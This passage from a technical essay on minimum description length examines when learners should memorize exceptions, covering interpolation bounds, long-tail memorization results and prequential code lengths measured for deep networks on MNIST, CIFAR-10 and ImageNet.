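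The facts come from a Pitman–Yor process, which statisticians explain with a restaurant. Customers arrive one at a time, and each joins an occupied table or starts a new one. Each table stands for a cluster of knowledge, and each customer for one more mention of it. If *K* tables are occupied and table *k* has *N_k* customers, the *n*-th customer joins table *k* with probability (*N_k* − δ)/(*n* − 1 + β) and starts a new table with probability (β + δ*K*)/(*n* − 1 + β), where δ (between 0 and 1) and β are parameters of the process. With δ = 1/2, β = 1 and 100 customers at 20 tables, the next customer has an 11% chance of starting a new table, a 29% chance of joining a particular table of 30, and a 0.5% chance of joining a particular customer who is sitting alone. Popular tables keep growing while new ones keep appearing. The frequency of the *i*-th most common cluster eventually falls in proportion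 to *i*^(−1/δ), so with δ = 1/2 a cluster ranked ten times lower is about a hundred times rarer.

For this source, Pan and colleagues derive an upper bound on redundancy, which is the number of bits a learner uses beyond what someone who already knew the source would need. With *N* sentences and the best possible learner, the average redundancy per sentence is at most of the order of

*d*_knw / *N*^(1−δ) + *n_s* *d*_syn / *N*,

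apart from logarithmic factors. Here *d*_knw is the number of parameters per cluster of knowledge, and *n_s* *d*_syn is the number of parameters for the syntax. With δ = 1/2, a hundred times as much text divides the syntax term by 100 but the knowledge term by only 10. Most of what remains to be learned is soon factual. In total, over all *N* sentences, the bound for facts grows in proportion to *N*^δ, which fits Pan and colleagues' assumption that the minimal sufficient statistic grows with the data.

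They also calculate how a model with room for *C* bits should divide them among the facts, assuming perfect knowledge of the source. The common facts get the most bits, and facts beyond a certain rank get none. That rank rises in proportion to *C*, and the remaining redundancy falls in proportion to *C*^(1−1/δ). With δ = 1/2, doubling the capacity halves the redundancy. The calculation ignores syntax and assumes that the error on each fact falls exponentially with the number of bits allocated to it.

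To test these predictions, Pan and colleagues generated profiles of 400,000 fictional people. Each had six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and each attribute had 50 sentence templates. Some people appeared far more often than others, following a power law. The training text had 1.45 billion tokens, and the researchers trained networks of about 3 million to 253 million parameters on it for four epochs.

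Small networks learned only about the people who appeared most often, and the loss on rarer people began to fall only in larger networks. A network with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about people who appeared fewer than 508 times, and further passes through the data didn't help. When everyone appeared equally often, the loss hardly changed until the networks reached a critical size, and then it fell sharply. This comparison is good evidence that frequency determines the order in which networks learn the facts. Pan and colleagues found a similar cutoff in networks trained on real web text. The smaller networks failed on questions about rarely mentioned facts, some of which larger networks could answer.

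The cutoff at 508 appearances is much higher than the break-even point of a two-part code. If storing a fact saves 20 bits each time it appears, 500 appearances save 10,000 bits, far more than the fact should take to store. The small network lacked these facts because it had no room for them, not because they were noise. Another experiment by Pan and colleagues supports this explanation. They taught new facts to trained networks while continuing to show them some of the old text. Networks filled to half their capacity still answered at least 99.6% of questions about the old facts correctly. Those filled to 120% of capacity dropped to 85.1% or 78.5%, depending on the format of the new text.

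On the structure function's curve, the small network is to the left of the minimal sufficient statistic, where the curve is still steep. A larger network that stores the missing facts can therefore be a longer hypothesis and still give a shorter total description. The experiments show networks acquiring facts in the order the theory predicts, but they don't directly establish that the total is shorter, because they measured loss and accuracy rather than the number of bits needed to describe the weights.

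### Rules and tables of recurring facts

None of these definitions separates general rules from long lists of recurring facts. Suppose one source produces sentences from a grammar that takes 10,000 bits to describe. Another picks people at random from a table of 400 and states their birthdays. The table takes 25 bits per person, which is also 10,000 bits. If the data sets are long enough and the programs predict each sentence separately, both sources have an epiplexity of about 10,000 bits, even though most people would say the first has a lot of structure and the second almost none.

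This is awkward for a measure of structure, particularly one that Finzi and colleagues hope will identify data from which a network can learn mechanisms it can reuse on new tasks. They contrast such mechanisms with memorized "superficial statistics". A table of birthdays doesn't help a network solve equations, however many bits the table contains.

They answer that epiplexity measures the amount of structural information "irrespective of its content" and doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. For example, they trained networks on chess games written with the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first gave a higher epiplexity, presumably because the network then had to work out how the position could have arisen. After further training, the position-first networks were much better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but about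 equally good at chess puzzles.

A network that has stored the table of birthdays will save bits on every later sentence about those 400 people, including sentences it has never seen. Memorizing coin tosses doesn't help predict later ones. This is a good reason to count recurring facts as structure, along with grammar, when the aim is to predict more data from the same source, but it doesn't show that the network has learned anything general.

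The slope of the structure function doesn't provide the missing distinction either. A rule that applies in every sentence saves far more bits for each bit stored than a rare fact does, so rules tend to come first. But a copyright notice with arbitrary wording that appears on a million web pages saves about a million bits for each bit stored. The restriction on "donate" from the previous section takes 25 bits and saves one bit per use, so with 10,000 uses it saves only 400 bits for each bit stored. Pan and colleagues accept this. They normally treat the exact phrasing of a fact as noise, but they include it in the sufficient statistic if people quote it widely enough.

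If larger models contain more structure in this sense, they may therefore have learned more general rules, stored more recurring facts, or both.

### Which exceptions count as structure

A random wrong label on a single photograph counts as randomness under all of these theories. Under the structure function, storing the label in the model saves at most as many bits as it adds. Under epiplexity, storing it increases the expected total description length if another data set would have different errors. The theories can disagree when one data set contains 20 copies of the photograph with the same wrong label. For models that predict each label separately, the structure function of that data set puts the wrong label in the minimal sufficient statistic, which counts it as structure. Epiplexity counts it as structure only if the copies would have the same wrong label in other data sets from the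 same source.

The phone number on the lost-dog notice is also randomness, because it is expected to appear so few times that storing it would take more bits than it would save.

"Went" is structure for a network with fixed weights, because it recurs in any large sample of English. Its arbitrariness makes no difference.

The choice between considering a single data set and considering all possible ones matters most for exceptions that belong to a rare group. In the earlier example, the rule that turns "-on" into "-a" takes 40 bits to state. Suppose each plural takes 10 bits in the data with the rule and 30 without it. In a data set that contains only "criteria", the rule saves 20 bits, which is less than the 40 needed to state it, so the structure function leaves it out. But suppose the source has 20 such nouns, each with a one-in-four chance of appearing in a data set. On average five of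 them appear and the rule saves 100 bits, so the best program includes it. The rule is then part of the source's epiplexity even if the data set at hand contains only one of the nouns. However, a learner who has seen only "criteria" doesn't know how many similar nouns the source contains, and the definition gives no way to find out.

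## The shortest program that fits every training label

In a two-part code, the sender can leave an exception in the data part when storing it in the hypothesis would take too many bits. But neural networks often fit exceptions anyway. Feldman (2019) points out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that deep networks typically get 95% to 100% of their training labels right, even when they get only 50% to 80% of new examples right. Large training sets inevitably contain some mislabeled examples, so the networks must have fitted many of those too. Fitting every training label, including the wrong ones, is called interpolation. It moves all the exceptions into the hypothesis, so the receiver can compute every label from the hypothesis and the data part is empty.

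A learner that interpolates can still prefer short hypotheses by returning the shortest one that fits all the labels. Yang, Li and colleagues define their learner this way.

### A rule plus a seed

In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, Manoj and Srebro (2023) worked out how long the shortest program that fits every training label is and how well it predicts. Suppose a rule is right on 18 of 20 training inputs, and each input is a string of 40 binary digits. Listing the two exceptional inputs takes 79 bits. A program can use fewer bits because it only has to give the right labels for the 20 training inputs, without recording which inputs they were.

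A random table marks each of the 2⁴⁰ possible inputs as an exception with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that it marks the two exceptions and none of the other 18 training inputs is 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸, or about one in 670. Among 4,096 such tables, at least one almost certainly gets all 20 right, and its number, which is the seed, takes only 12 bits. To label an input, the program applies the rule and reverses the resulting label if the table with that number marks the input.

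In general, if a rule *h* gets a fraction ε of *m* labels wrong, a random table that marks inputs with probability ε is right about all of them with probability

ε^(ε*m*) × (1 − ε)^((1 − ε)*m*) = 2^(−*m*·*H*(ε)),

where *H*(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the binary entropy. (The *H* in *L(H)* still stands for a hypothesis.) The binary entropy is the number of bits per label needed to say where the rule is wrong, about 0.081 for an error rate of 1% and 0.469 for 10%. Finding a suitable table takes about 2^(*m*·*H*(ε)) attempts, so writing down its number takes about *m*·*H*(ε) bits.

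The sender and receiver have to agree on the tables before they see the data, so a single collection must contain a suitable table for every possible training set. Manoj and Srebro prove that such a collection exists if the seed has

*r* = *m*·*H*(ε) + log₂ *m* + log₂ *b* + 1 bits,

where *b* is the number of digits in an input. Suppose someone generates 2^*r* tables at random. For any one training set, the expected number of suitable tables is 2^*r* × 2^(−*m*·*H*(ε)) = 2*mb*, so the chance that none is suitable is at most e^(−2*mb*). There are fewer than 2^(*m*(*b*+1)) possible training sets, which is at most e^(1.39*mb*). Adding up the chances of failure over all of them gives a total below 1, so at least one collection works for every training set. For the 20 inputs above, the seed would have about 20 bits, still far fewer than 79.

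The tables are too large to put in the program, so it contains instructions for finding them. It goes through all possible collections of tables in a fixed order and stops at the first one that works for every training set. Manoj and Srebro put the length of these instructions at under 1,000 bits, however large the data set is. The shortest interpolating program therefore has at most about |*h*| + *m*·*H*(ε) bits, plus this constant and terms that grow only with the logarithms of *m* and *b*. Here |*h*| is the length of the rule.

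No computer could finish the search, because even with 20 inputs and a 20-bit seed, the number of collections to go through has about 10¹⁸ binary digits. The result is still valid, since program length doesn't count computing time, but nobody could build the learner it describes. Manoj and Srebro left open whether anything similar holds for programs that run quickly. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, showed that it does for neural networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. They replaced the search with an efficient generator that a 14-layer network can compute. Such a network stores the errors in about *m*·*H*(ε) weights if the number of examples is much larger than the square of the input length.

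### Why the shorter program predicts worse

Suppose a million training examples have 40-digit inputs, and a careless worker has reversed each label with 10% probability. A short rule gives the correct label for every input. The table below compares three ways of describing the worker's labels, leaving out the bits for the rule itself, which all three need. The same worker labels the new cases, so even the correct rule disagrees with 10% of those labels.

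| Description | Bits added to the hypothesis | Bits in the data part | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0 | 469,000 | 10% |
| Rule and a list of the exceptional inputs | 2,480,000 | 0 | 10% |
| Rule and a seed | 469,000 | 0 | 18% |

The list marks only 100,000 of about a trillion possible inputs, so it barely changes predictions for other inputs. The seed's table marks 10% of all inputs, whether or not they were in the training set. On a new case, the program is wrong if the worker reversed the label or the table marks the input, but not both. This has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, or 2ε(1 − ε) in general. The seed stores the same errors in about a fifth of the bits, but nearly doubles the error rate.

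The rule alone and the rule with a seed have almost the same total length, but very different error rates. Preferring short total codes therefore gives hardly any reason to choose the better predictor.

A shorter program than this construction may exist, but Manoj and Srebro prove that even the shortest one can't predict much better. On average, any program that fits all the labels must hold 469,000 bits of information about the worker's errors, however it encodes them. A program only slightly longer than that has no room for information about which inputs were in the training set, so it can't treat them differently from new ones. Since it disagrees with the rule on 10% of the training inputs, it must also disagree with it on about 10% of new inputs. By their formula, a program that fits all the labels but disagrees with the rule on only 1% of new inputs needs at least 677,000 bits on average.

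The figure of 18% assumes that the worker is equally careless with all inputs. Suppose instead that the labels are coin tosses on an easily recognized fifth of the inputs and correct on the rest. The best rule again errs on 10% of new cases, but now so does the shortest program that fits every training label, because its random reversals fall only on inputs where no prediction could do better than chance.

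Manoj and Srebro also give a guarantee for the "agnostic" case, which assumes nothing about where the errors fall. A program with error rate *q* fits *m* examples by luck with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*. There are at most 2^ℓ programs of ℓ bits, so probably none with an error rate much above 1 − 2^(−ℓ/*m*) will fit all the examples. When ℓ/*m* = *H*(0.1), that threshold is about 28%. Manoj and Srebro don't know whether the shortest program's error ever exceeds 18% when the best rule errs on 10%.

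Harel and colleagues prove that, with 10% independent noise, the error rate of the smallest networks that fit the labels also approaches 18%, and that the 28% bound holds for other kinds of noise. They obtain similar results for a network whose weights are drawn at random from all the settings that fit the labels, even if it has many more weights than it needs.

### Changing the price of the hypothesis

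Zhu and Srebro study learners that minimize λ·*L(H)* plus the data length. Interpolation is the limiting case as λ approaches zero. In a general programming language, fitting every label does limited harm because the language can describe random-looking exceptions briefly. Other description languages may not be able to. Zhu and Srebro calculate the error rate that the learner approaches with unlimited data under the worst combination of language and data source. If the best available rule errs on 10% of cases, their formulas give the following results.

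| Weight on the hypothesis length | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | 73% |
| λ = 0.5 | 48% |
| λ = 1 | 28% |
| λ = 2 | 17% |
| λ = 10 | 11% |
| λ grows in proportion to √*m* | 10% |

For λ up to 1, the worst-case error is 1 − 2^(−*H*(ε)/λ). When λ falls below *H*(ε), here 0.469, the learner can do worse than guessing, and as λ approaches zero the worst-case error approaches 100%. Any fixed λ leaves some excess error. The excess disappears if λ grows with *m* but more slowly than *m*/log *m*. If λ exceeds about 10*m*, the learner's output can be almost independent of the data, and the worst-case error rises to 50%.

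Zhu and Srebro's construction for λ = 1 (the ordinary two-part code) gives the learner one good predictor, with an error rate of 10%, and an endless numbered list of bad ones. Suppose each bad predictor is wrong on 27% of cases, independently of the others, and naming predictor number *i* takes about log₂ *i* bits. With 10,000 examples, a bad predictor gets every label right with probability 0.73^10,000, so the first to do so is probably around number 2^4,540, and naming it takes about 4,540 bits. The good predictor has a short name, but correcting its roughly 1,000 errors takes about 4,690 bits, so that bad predictor gives the shorter total. More data doesn't help, because both lengths grow in proportion to the number of examples.

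Grünwald and Langford found this kind of failure in 2004, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. In their example, the learner's error rate reaches *H*(ε)/2, where ε is the best rule's error rate. The learner errs on 23% when the best rule errs on 10%, and the gap is widest when the best rule errs on 20% and the learner on 36%. They had no upper limit for the two-part code, which Zhu and Srebro later supplied. Grünwald and Langford also show how much the result depends on the description language. If naming bad predictor number *k* took 2 log₂ *k* bits instead of log₂ *k*, their argument would give about 12% instead of 23%.

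These are worst-case results, and they rely on a false assumption about noise. The two-part code treats the best rule's errors as random, as if nothing else in the input could predict them. In Zhu and Srebro's construction, each bad predictor carries independent evidence about the label. A vote among many of them would almost always be right, but a learner that must pick a single predictor can't use that evidence.

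When the noise is independent of the input, the ordinary two-part learner approaches the best error rate of 10%. The amount of data it needs depends on the language and the source, and no single number of examples is enough for all of them. Zhu and Srebro can guarantee only an error rate of 18% for all languages at once. A correct noise model doesn't help a learner that must interpolate. The shortest interpolating program approached 18% under this kind of noise, however much data it had. The two-part learner does better because it can leave the worker's mistakes in the data.

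### Why a single example can be worth storing

In these examples a short rule already gives the best prediction for every input, so storing exceptions can't improve predictions. Feldman argues that many of the examples classifiers memorize are rare cases that no rule would have predicted. Photographs labeled "bird", for instance, fall into groups that differ by species and angle. A few groups are common and many are rare, so many appear in the training set only once, as a single example called a singleton. If nothing else in the data predicts a singleton's label, a learner has to memorize it to have a good chance of labeling other members of the group correctly.

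Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common the group is, which the learner can't tell from a single example. In a training set of *n* examples, a group that makes up one in *n* cases will often appear once, and it will appear about once more in the next *n* cases. A far rarer group may also happen to appear once and then practically never again. The learner therefore has to memorize both to benefit from the first.

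Feldman calculates what it costs not to. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group, the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n*−1)],

and each singleton that the learner fails to fit adds at least τ₁ to its expected error. Suppose there are 50,000 groups, the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, and the training set has 50,000 examples. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit the singletons has an error rate of about 22%, compared with 15% for the best possible learner. If no group has a frequency near 1/*n*, the cost almost vanishes.

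A τ₁ of 0.47/*n* means that a singleton's group will appear on average 0.47 times in the next *n* cases. If storing the label takes as many bits as it saves per use, that is too few to meet the break-even condition *r* × *s* > *c*. Storing it still improves the error rate, which excludes the bits in the model. If the model labels a hundred times as much data as it trained on, the stored label will be useful 47 times on average and will shorten the code as well. A learner that weighs the length of its hypothesis against the training data alone has no reason to store the label.

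The argument applies even to some wrong labels. When a group has only one example and its label is probably right, the learner's best guess is that label, although some such labels will be wrong. If the group has many other examples, the learner can infer the correct label from them, and memorizing the wrong one may do harm.

Feldman has to assume that what a learner stores about one member of a group affects its predictions for the others. Nearest-neighbor methods, which copy the label of the most similar stored example, work this way, and he expects neural networks to as well. The seeded table does not work this way, because two photographs of the same rare bird are different strings of digits and the table marks each one independently.

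Experiments by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang provide some direct evidence for the theory. They found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the model much less accurate on the test image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* argues that memorizing such examples can also help with new cases that combine several rare features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the proofs that memorization is necessary apply to typical data sets.

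### Tasks that require storing whole examples

Feldman's argument requires the learner to memorize labels. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) constructed tasks in which every accurate learner must also store a large part of the examples themselves, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of these tasks, each example is a string of binary digits from a cluster, and its label is the cluster's name. Each cluster fixes the digits at certain positions and leaves the others random. Suppose the strings have 10,000 digits, each cluster fixes 500 of them, and the learner has seen one example from each of 1,000 clusters. A new string agrees with the stored example from its own cluster at about 5,250 positions. It agrees with an unrelated example at about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50.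 The learner finds the right cluster about 95% of the time by choosing the stored example with the most agreements.

A single example doesn't show which positions are fixed, so the learner can't keep only those. If it keeps only half the digits to save space, the expected gap shrinks from 250 to 125, while the typical variation falls only from 50 to 35. It then picks the wrong cluster more than a third of the time. Brown and colleagues prove that, for suitable versions of the task with *n* examples of *d* digits, any nearly optimal model must store a number of bits proportional to *nd*, not counting anything it has learned about the clusters themselves.

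In another of their tasks, each group has its own long reference string. Each training example is a slightly garbled beginning of that string, and the learner has to predict the next digit. A test question can stop at any position, so the model needs the whole stored beginning. It must therefore hold nearly all the information in a large set of examples. These results don't measure how easily someone could extract that information, but extraction can be easy. When Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the cluster task and attacked them, they recovered over 97% of the digits of the singletons on average.

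These bounds hold however the weights are encoded, because no code can make the average encoded length of a model smaller than the amount of information the model holds about its training data.

The cluster task has short, accurate hypotheses. Someone who knew the clusters could recognize each one by checking about 20 of its fixed positions, which would take roughly 300 bits per cluster instead of 10,000. But the learner can't find this hypothesis from one example per cluster, and preferring short codes doesn't help. Each label takes only about ten bits in the data part of a two-part code, so the shortest such code for the labels would never include a stored example, which takes thousands. If the learner had to fit every label, it could still do so with about ten bits per example, using something like the seeded table. That program would reproduce all the training labels but recognize new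 members of the clusters no better than chance.

More data reduces the need to memorize. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) quantifies this for the simpler problem of deciding whether a string belongs to one particular cluster. With *n* examples from a cluster whose members scatter around a center, an accurate model must hold about *d*/*n* bits about those examples beyond its information about the cluster itself, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For clusters with fixed positions, as in the task above, it must hold about *d*/2^(2*n*) bits, so each further example divides the amount by four. For strings of 10,000 digits, the amount falls from the order of 10,000 bits with one example to the order of ten with five. Each further example agrees with the earlier ones at only about half of the random positions,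 so the fixed positions soon become easy to identify. Simple algorithms come close to these lower limits.

In such tasks, an accurate learner may therefore need a long hypothesis at first and a shorter one later. This is the opposite of Grünwald's example, in which MDL chose polynomials of higher degree as the data accumulated. Brown and colleagues assume that the groups are independent, so learning about one doesn't help with another. They acknowledge that this is a significant simplification for language and images, but they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it.

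### The test cases when every label must fit

A learner that fits every training label has to store the random wrong ones. At a noise level of 10%, each wrong label adds about 4.7 bits to the shortest program, but that program reverses the rule's label on 10% of new inputs. Listing a wrong label explicitly takes about 25 bits and does almost no harm to predictions. Leaving the wrong label out of the model would give equally good predictions with a shorter hypothesis, unless the photograph is the only example of its group and the learner has no better guess.

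The phone number on the lost-dog notice adds at least 23 bits to a model that must reproduce it. A learner can't predict from a single example whether the number will appear again, so Feldman's argument supports storing such facts when enough of them recur.

The requirement to fit all the data makes no difference for "went", because a good predictor would store it anyway. The more often an item has appeared, the more often it can be expected to appear again, so leaving out a recurring fact reduces accuracy more than leaving out one that appeared only once.

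The way the model stores the exception matters most with "criteria". A seeded table could record in very few bits that the word breaks the "-s" rule, but this would not help with "phenomena". A longer hypothesis that contains the whole word lets the learner notice the ending it shares with "phenomena" and eventually replace the separate entries with a shorter rule.

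## Codes that learn as they go

A prequential code encodes each example with a model trained on the earlier ones, then updates the model before encoding the next. It has no separate hypothesis part, so it doesn't need a code for the weights. Dawid (1984) introduced the prequential approach to statistics in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. The name combines "predictive" and "sequential". *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits Dawid with the principle and Rissanen with refining it for MDL.

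### Two copies of one learner

Suppose a sender has 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits with their labels, and the receiver has only the pictures. Both start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first label using that network's probabilities. Once the receiver has decoded it, both parties train on the first picture and its label. They follow the same procedure, so they arrive at the same new weights, which they use for the second label, and so on to the end. The total length is

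*L*_preq = Σ −log₂ *p*(*y_i* | *x_i*, θ_(*i*−1)), summed over *i* = 1, …, *n*,

where θ_(*i*−1) stands for the weights after training on the first *i* − 1 examples.

The sender never transmits the weights, because the receiver can compute them from the labels already decoded. Yang and colleagues point out that the message encodes only labels, yet the receiver ends up with the trained network as well as the data.

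For this to work, the two parties must agree beforehand on the network's architecture, its starting weights, the order of the examples, the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes), all its settings, and a rule for when to stop training. Training usually involves random choices, so Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, have both parties start from the same random seed.

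Retraining a network after each of 60,000 labels would take far too much computing. Blier and Ollivier retrained only at certain points and used the same weights for the whole block of labels up to the next point. On the digits, they encoded the first 8 labels with equal probabilities for all ten classes, trained on those 8, encoded the next 8, trained on all 16, and kept doubling. A network trained on 32,768 examples encoded the last 27,232 labels. If the blocks end at *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t_S* = *n* and there are *K* classes, the length is

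*t*₁ log₂ *K* + Σ_*s* Σ_*i* −log₂ *p*(*y_i* | *x_i*, θ_(*t_s*)),

where *s* runs from 1 to *S* − 1 and *i* runs over the block from *t_s* + 1 to *t*_(*s*+1). Growing blocks make sense because a network improves quickly on its first examples and slowly later. Even so, Marty and colleagues kept to small images and yes-or-no labels because each retraining has to run until the network stops improving.

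### What an exception costs

Suppose the learner's rule gives a certain label a probability of 0.01 and the label occurs anyway. Encoding it takes −log₂ 0.01, or 6.64 bits. The sender has to send these bits before either party can learn from the label, so the first occurrence takes 6.64 bits whether or not the learner then stores the exception. If the learner does store it and gives it a probability of 0.9 from then on, each repeat takes 0.15 bits. Twenty occurrences then take about 9.5 bits in total, compared with 133 if the learner never stores the exception.

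A prequential code uses no bits to describe an entry in the hypothesis, so the break-even condition *r* × *s* > *c* doesn't apply. Storage saves about 6.5 bits at the second occurrence and at each later one.

The earlier example of 1,000 items that each appear 20 times also shows the saving. A fixed rule with 99% confidence needed 1,616 bits to encode the labels. A learner that starts with the same rule and stores each of the ten exceptions the first time it appears needs about 382. Of those bits, 66 encode the exceptions' first appearances, 29 encode their repeats, and 287 encode the 19,800 ordinary labels, because the rule gives each of these a probability of 99% rather than 100%.

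Real networks may need several encounters to store an exception. If its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1, then 0.5, then 0.9 with successive encounters, the twenty occurrences take about 13.5 bits. Encoding in blocks can take many more bits. If all twenty occurrences fall in one block, they take 133 bits, even with a learner that would have stored the exception at once, because the weights don't change until the block ends.

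Memorizing an exception that never recurs doesn't change the total code length unless it affects other predictions. Suppose a network memorizes a photograph of a cat labeled "dog", and this lowers the probability it gives to the correct label of a similar cat later in the data from 0.99 to 0.5. Encoding that later label then takes 1 bit instead of 0.015.

The disturbance is worse when all the labels are random. Networks can fit such labels perfectly, but no code can shorten them much. With ten classes, a code that gives every class equal probability uses 3.32 bits per label. A network that had memorized the earlier labels might give one class a probability of 0.9 on each new picture and split the rest evenly among the other nine. It would be right one time in ten and would need about 5.9 bits per label.

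### Measurements on deep networks

Blier and Ollivier asked whether networks with millions of parameters compress their training labels at all once the code includes the model. They compared several codes on two standard ten-class image sets, the 60,000 digits of MNIST and the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10.

| Code for the labels | MNIST (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for all classes | 199 | 166 |
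| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Two-part, weights in a random subspace | over 9.28 | over 92.8 |
| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 34.6 |

The figures for the two-part codes cover only the weights, so the full codes would be longer. Even compressed weights took more bits than sending the labels directly. The random subspace method did better because training adjusts only a few directions in the space of weights. For MNIST, 290 numbers of 32 bits each were enough, but that network classified only 90% of new digits correctly. The best prequential code for MNIST used a network with eight convolutional layers, a design suited to images. The code took 4.10 kilobits, 0.021 times the length of the code with equal probabilities, and the final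 network classified 99.5% of new digits correctly. Blier and Ollivier conclude that a large number of parameters is no obstacle to compression.

The variational code is the traditional way to count the bits in a network's weights. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution, and a wide distribution means that the weight needs little precision. Its length is

KL(β‖α) + E_β[−log₂ *p*_θ(*Y* | *X*)],

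where α is a distribution over the weights agreed in advance, β is the one found by training, and KL measures how many extra bits β requires relative to α. Although training minimized this very length, the result on MNIST was more than five times as long as the prequential code.

Blier and Ollivier could not determine why. The optimization may have been imperfect, or the distributions they used for β, which treat the weights as independent, may have been too simple. Or perhaps even an exact Bayesian code, which averages over all possible weights, would be longer than the prequential one. They doubted that the choice of α was the cause, since several choices gave similar results. However, He and Lin found that the choice of α mattered a lot when they encoded the MNIST images themselves. Only a narrow range of widths for α worked well, and leaving α out worked best.

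Classical theory didn't predict such a gap. For a well-behaved statistical model with *d* parameters, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes are all about *nH* + (*d*/2) log₂ *n* bits long, where *H* is the unavoidable randomness per label. With a million parameters and 60,000 labels, the second term would be nearly eight million bits. Deep networks satisfy none of the formula's assumptions, so it is no reason to expect the stored information to grow with the parameter count.

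Large networks predict badly at first because they overfit the first few examples. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted new labels better than equal probabilities after about 1,000 examples, but its running total of bits fell below that of the simple code only after 5,000. Switching to whichever model predicted each block best reduced the total from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits, including the bits needed to encode the choices.

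*Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) shortened the codes further by replacing retraining in blocks with continual updates. The learner encodes each small batch of new labels, uses it to correct the network's overall confidence, and then trains on it. Several "replay streams" also reread the earlier data from the beginning, so the network keeps training on old examples. This reduced the code for the MNIST labels to about 3.0 kilobits and the code for the CIFAR-10 labels to about 32 kilobits. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the total fell from about 4.8 to 2.8 megabits. Retraining from scratch still did better on one data set when computing was plentiful, apparently because a network that starts from earlier weights can generalize less well.

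Bigger networks often gave shorter codes in these experiments. On ImageNet, a 101-layer network did better than shallower ones from the start of the sequence, and on another data set, narrower networks did worse throughout. The results don't show how much of the difference came from learning better general rules and how much from storing exceptions better.

Another experiment by Bornschein and colleagues shows that a prequential code measures how fast a model learns as well as how well it predicts after training. Each picture contained three overlapping digits, one red, one green and one blue, and the red digit was the label. After training on 100,000 pictures, networks that saw all three colors predicted about as well as networks that saw only red. The code based on red alone was still about 430 bits shorter, because the networks that saw all three colors made worse predictions on roughly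 the first 2,000 examples, before they learned to ignore the green and blue digits.

### The length of the learner

A receiver who doesn't already have the learner needs a description of it too. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, write the condition as

*L*_preq(*D*; *T*) + *K(T)* ≥ *K(D)*,

where *K(T)* is the length of the shortest program for the learner *T*. Without the second term, a "learner" with all the labels written into its program could predict each one with certainty, and the code would have no length at all.

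For ordinary training, Elmoznino and colleagues treat *K(T)* as close to zero. Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024), in *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, suggest the length of the source code, including the libraries it needs, as an upper limit on it. They leave this length out of their comparisons because their methods differ by only a few lines. That is reasonable for comparisons, but the omission matters for absolute figures. The 4.10-kilobit code for MNIST is about 500 bytes, less than a page of source code, so it is short only for someone who already has the learner or will use it on many data sets. The learner's length doesn't affect whether it should store an exception, because that length is the same either way.

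The length doesn't cancel when the learner is a trained network. In in-context learning, a model learns from examples in its input without changing its weights. Elmoznino and colleagues show that this is prequential coding. The weights are the learner *T*, and the network's internal activity after reading the first *i* − 1 examples serves as the model θ_(*i*−1). The usual training loss, summed over a sequence, is exactly the prequential code length. If such a model meets an unexpected name and then predicts it later in the same document, the name takes many bits to encode the first time and few afterwards, as in the example with 6.64 bits.

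But the weights of an in-context learner may take millions of bits. If a learner takes a million bits and saves 200 bits on each data set, it has to encode more than 5,000 data sets to save anything overall. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore trained theirs on 10,000 small tasks, so that it couldn't just memorize one of them. They compared it with a version trained to predict examples already in its input. The learner trained to predict new examples did better when given few examples, and the two did equally well when given many. A learner can still fail on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, was worse at predicting the scores of guesses in the code-breaking game Mastermind than a baseline that used only the frequency of each score.

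A learner can also become better at storing arbitrary facts. Bornschein and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of 100 tasks, each of which randomly assigned ten kinds of handwritten characters to ten labels. The tasks changed without warning, and the network couldn't infer the new labels from earlier tasks. It did poorly on the first 20 tasks or so, but after about 30, it needed only a few examples to learn a new assignment. The first appearance of each pairing was still unpredictable, but repeats soon took fewer bits to encode.

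Pretraining moves bits from the message into what the sender and receiver share. Marty and colleagues describe a pretrained network as having absorbed structure "for free" before the new data arrive. If the shared network already gives our exception a probability of 0.9, its twenty occurrences take 3 bits instead of 9.5. The other 6.5 bits went into an earlier message or into the shared weights. The size of those weights is a central problem for claims about compression by language models.

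### Order and repeated passes

A prequential code can have the same length whatever the order of the examples. In what He and Lin call a Bayesian mixture code, the learner averages the predictions of all possible weights, giving more influence to those that have predicted well so far. If the learner treats the examples as independent once the weights are known, the total code length is the same in any order. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, and Elmoznino and colleagues note that the order can change the code length substantially.

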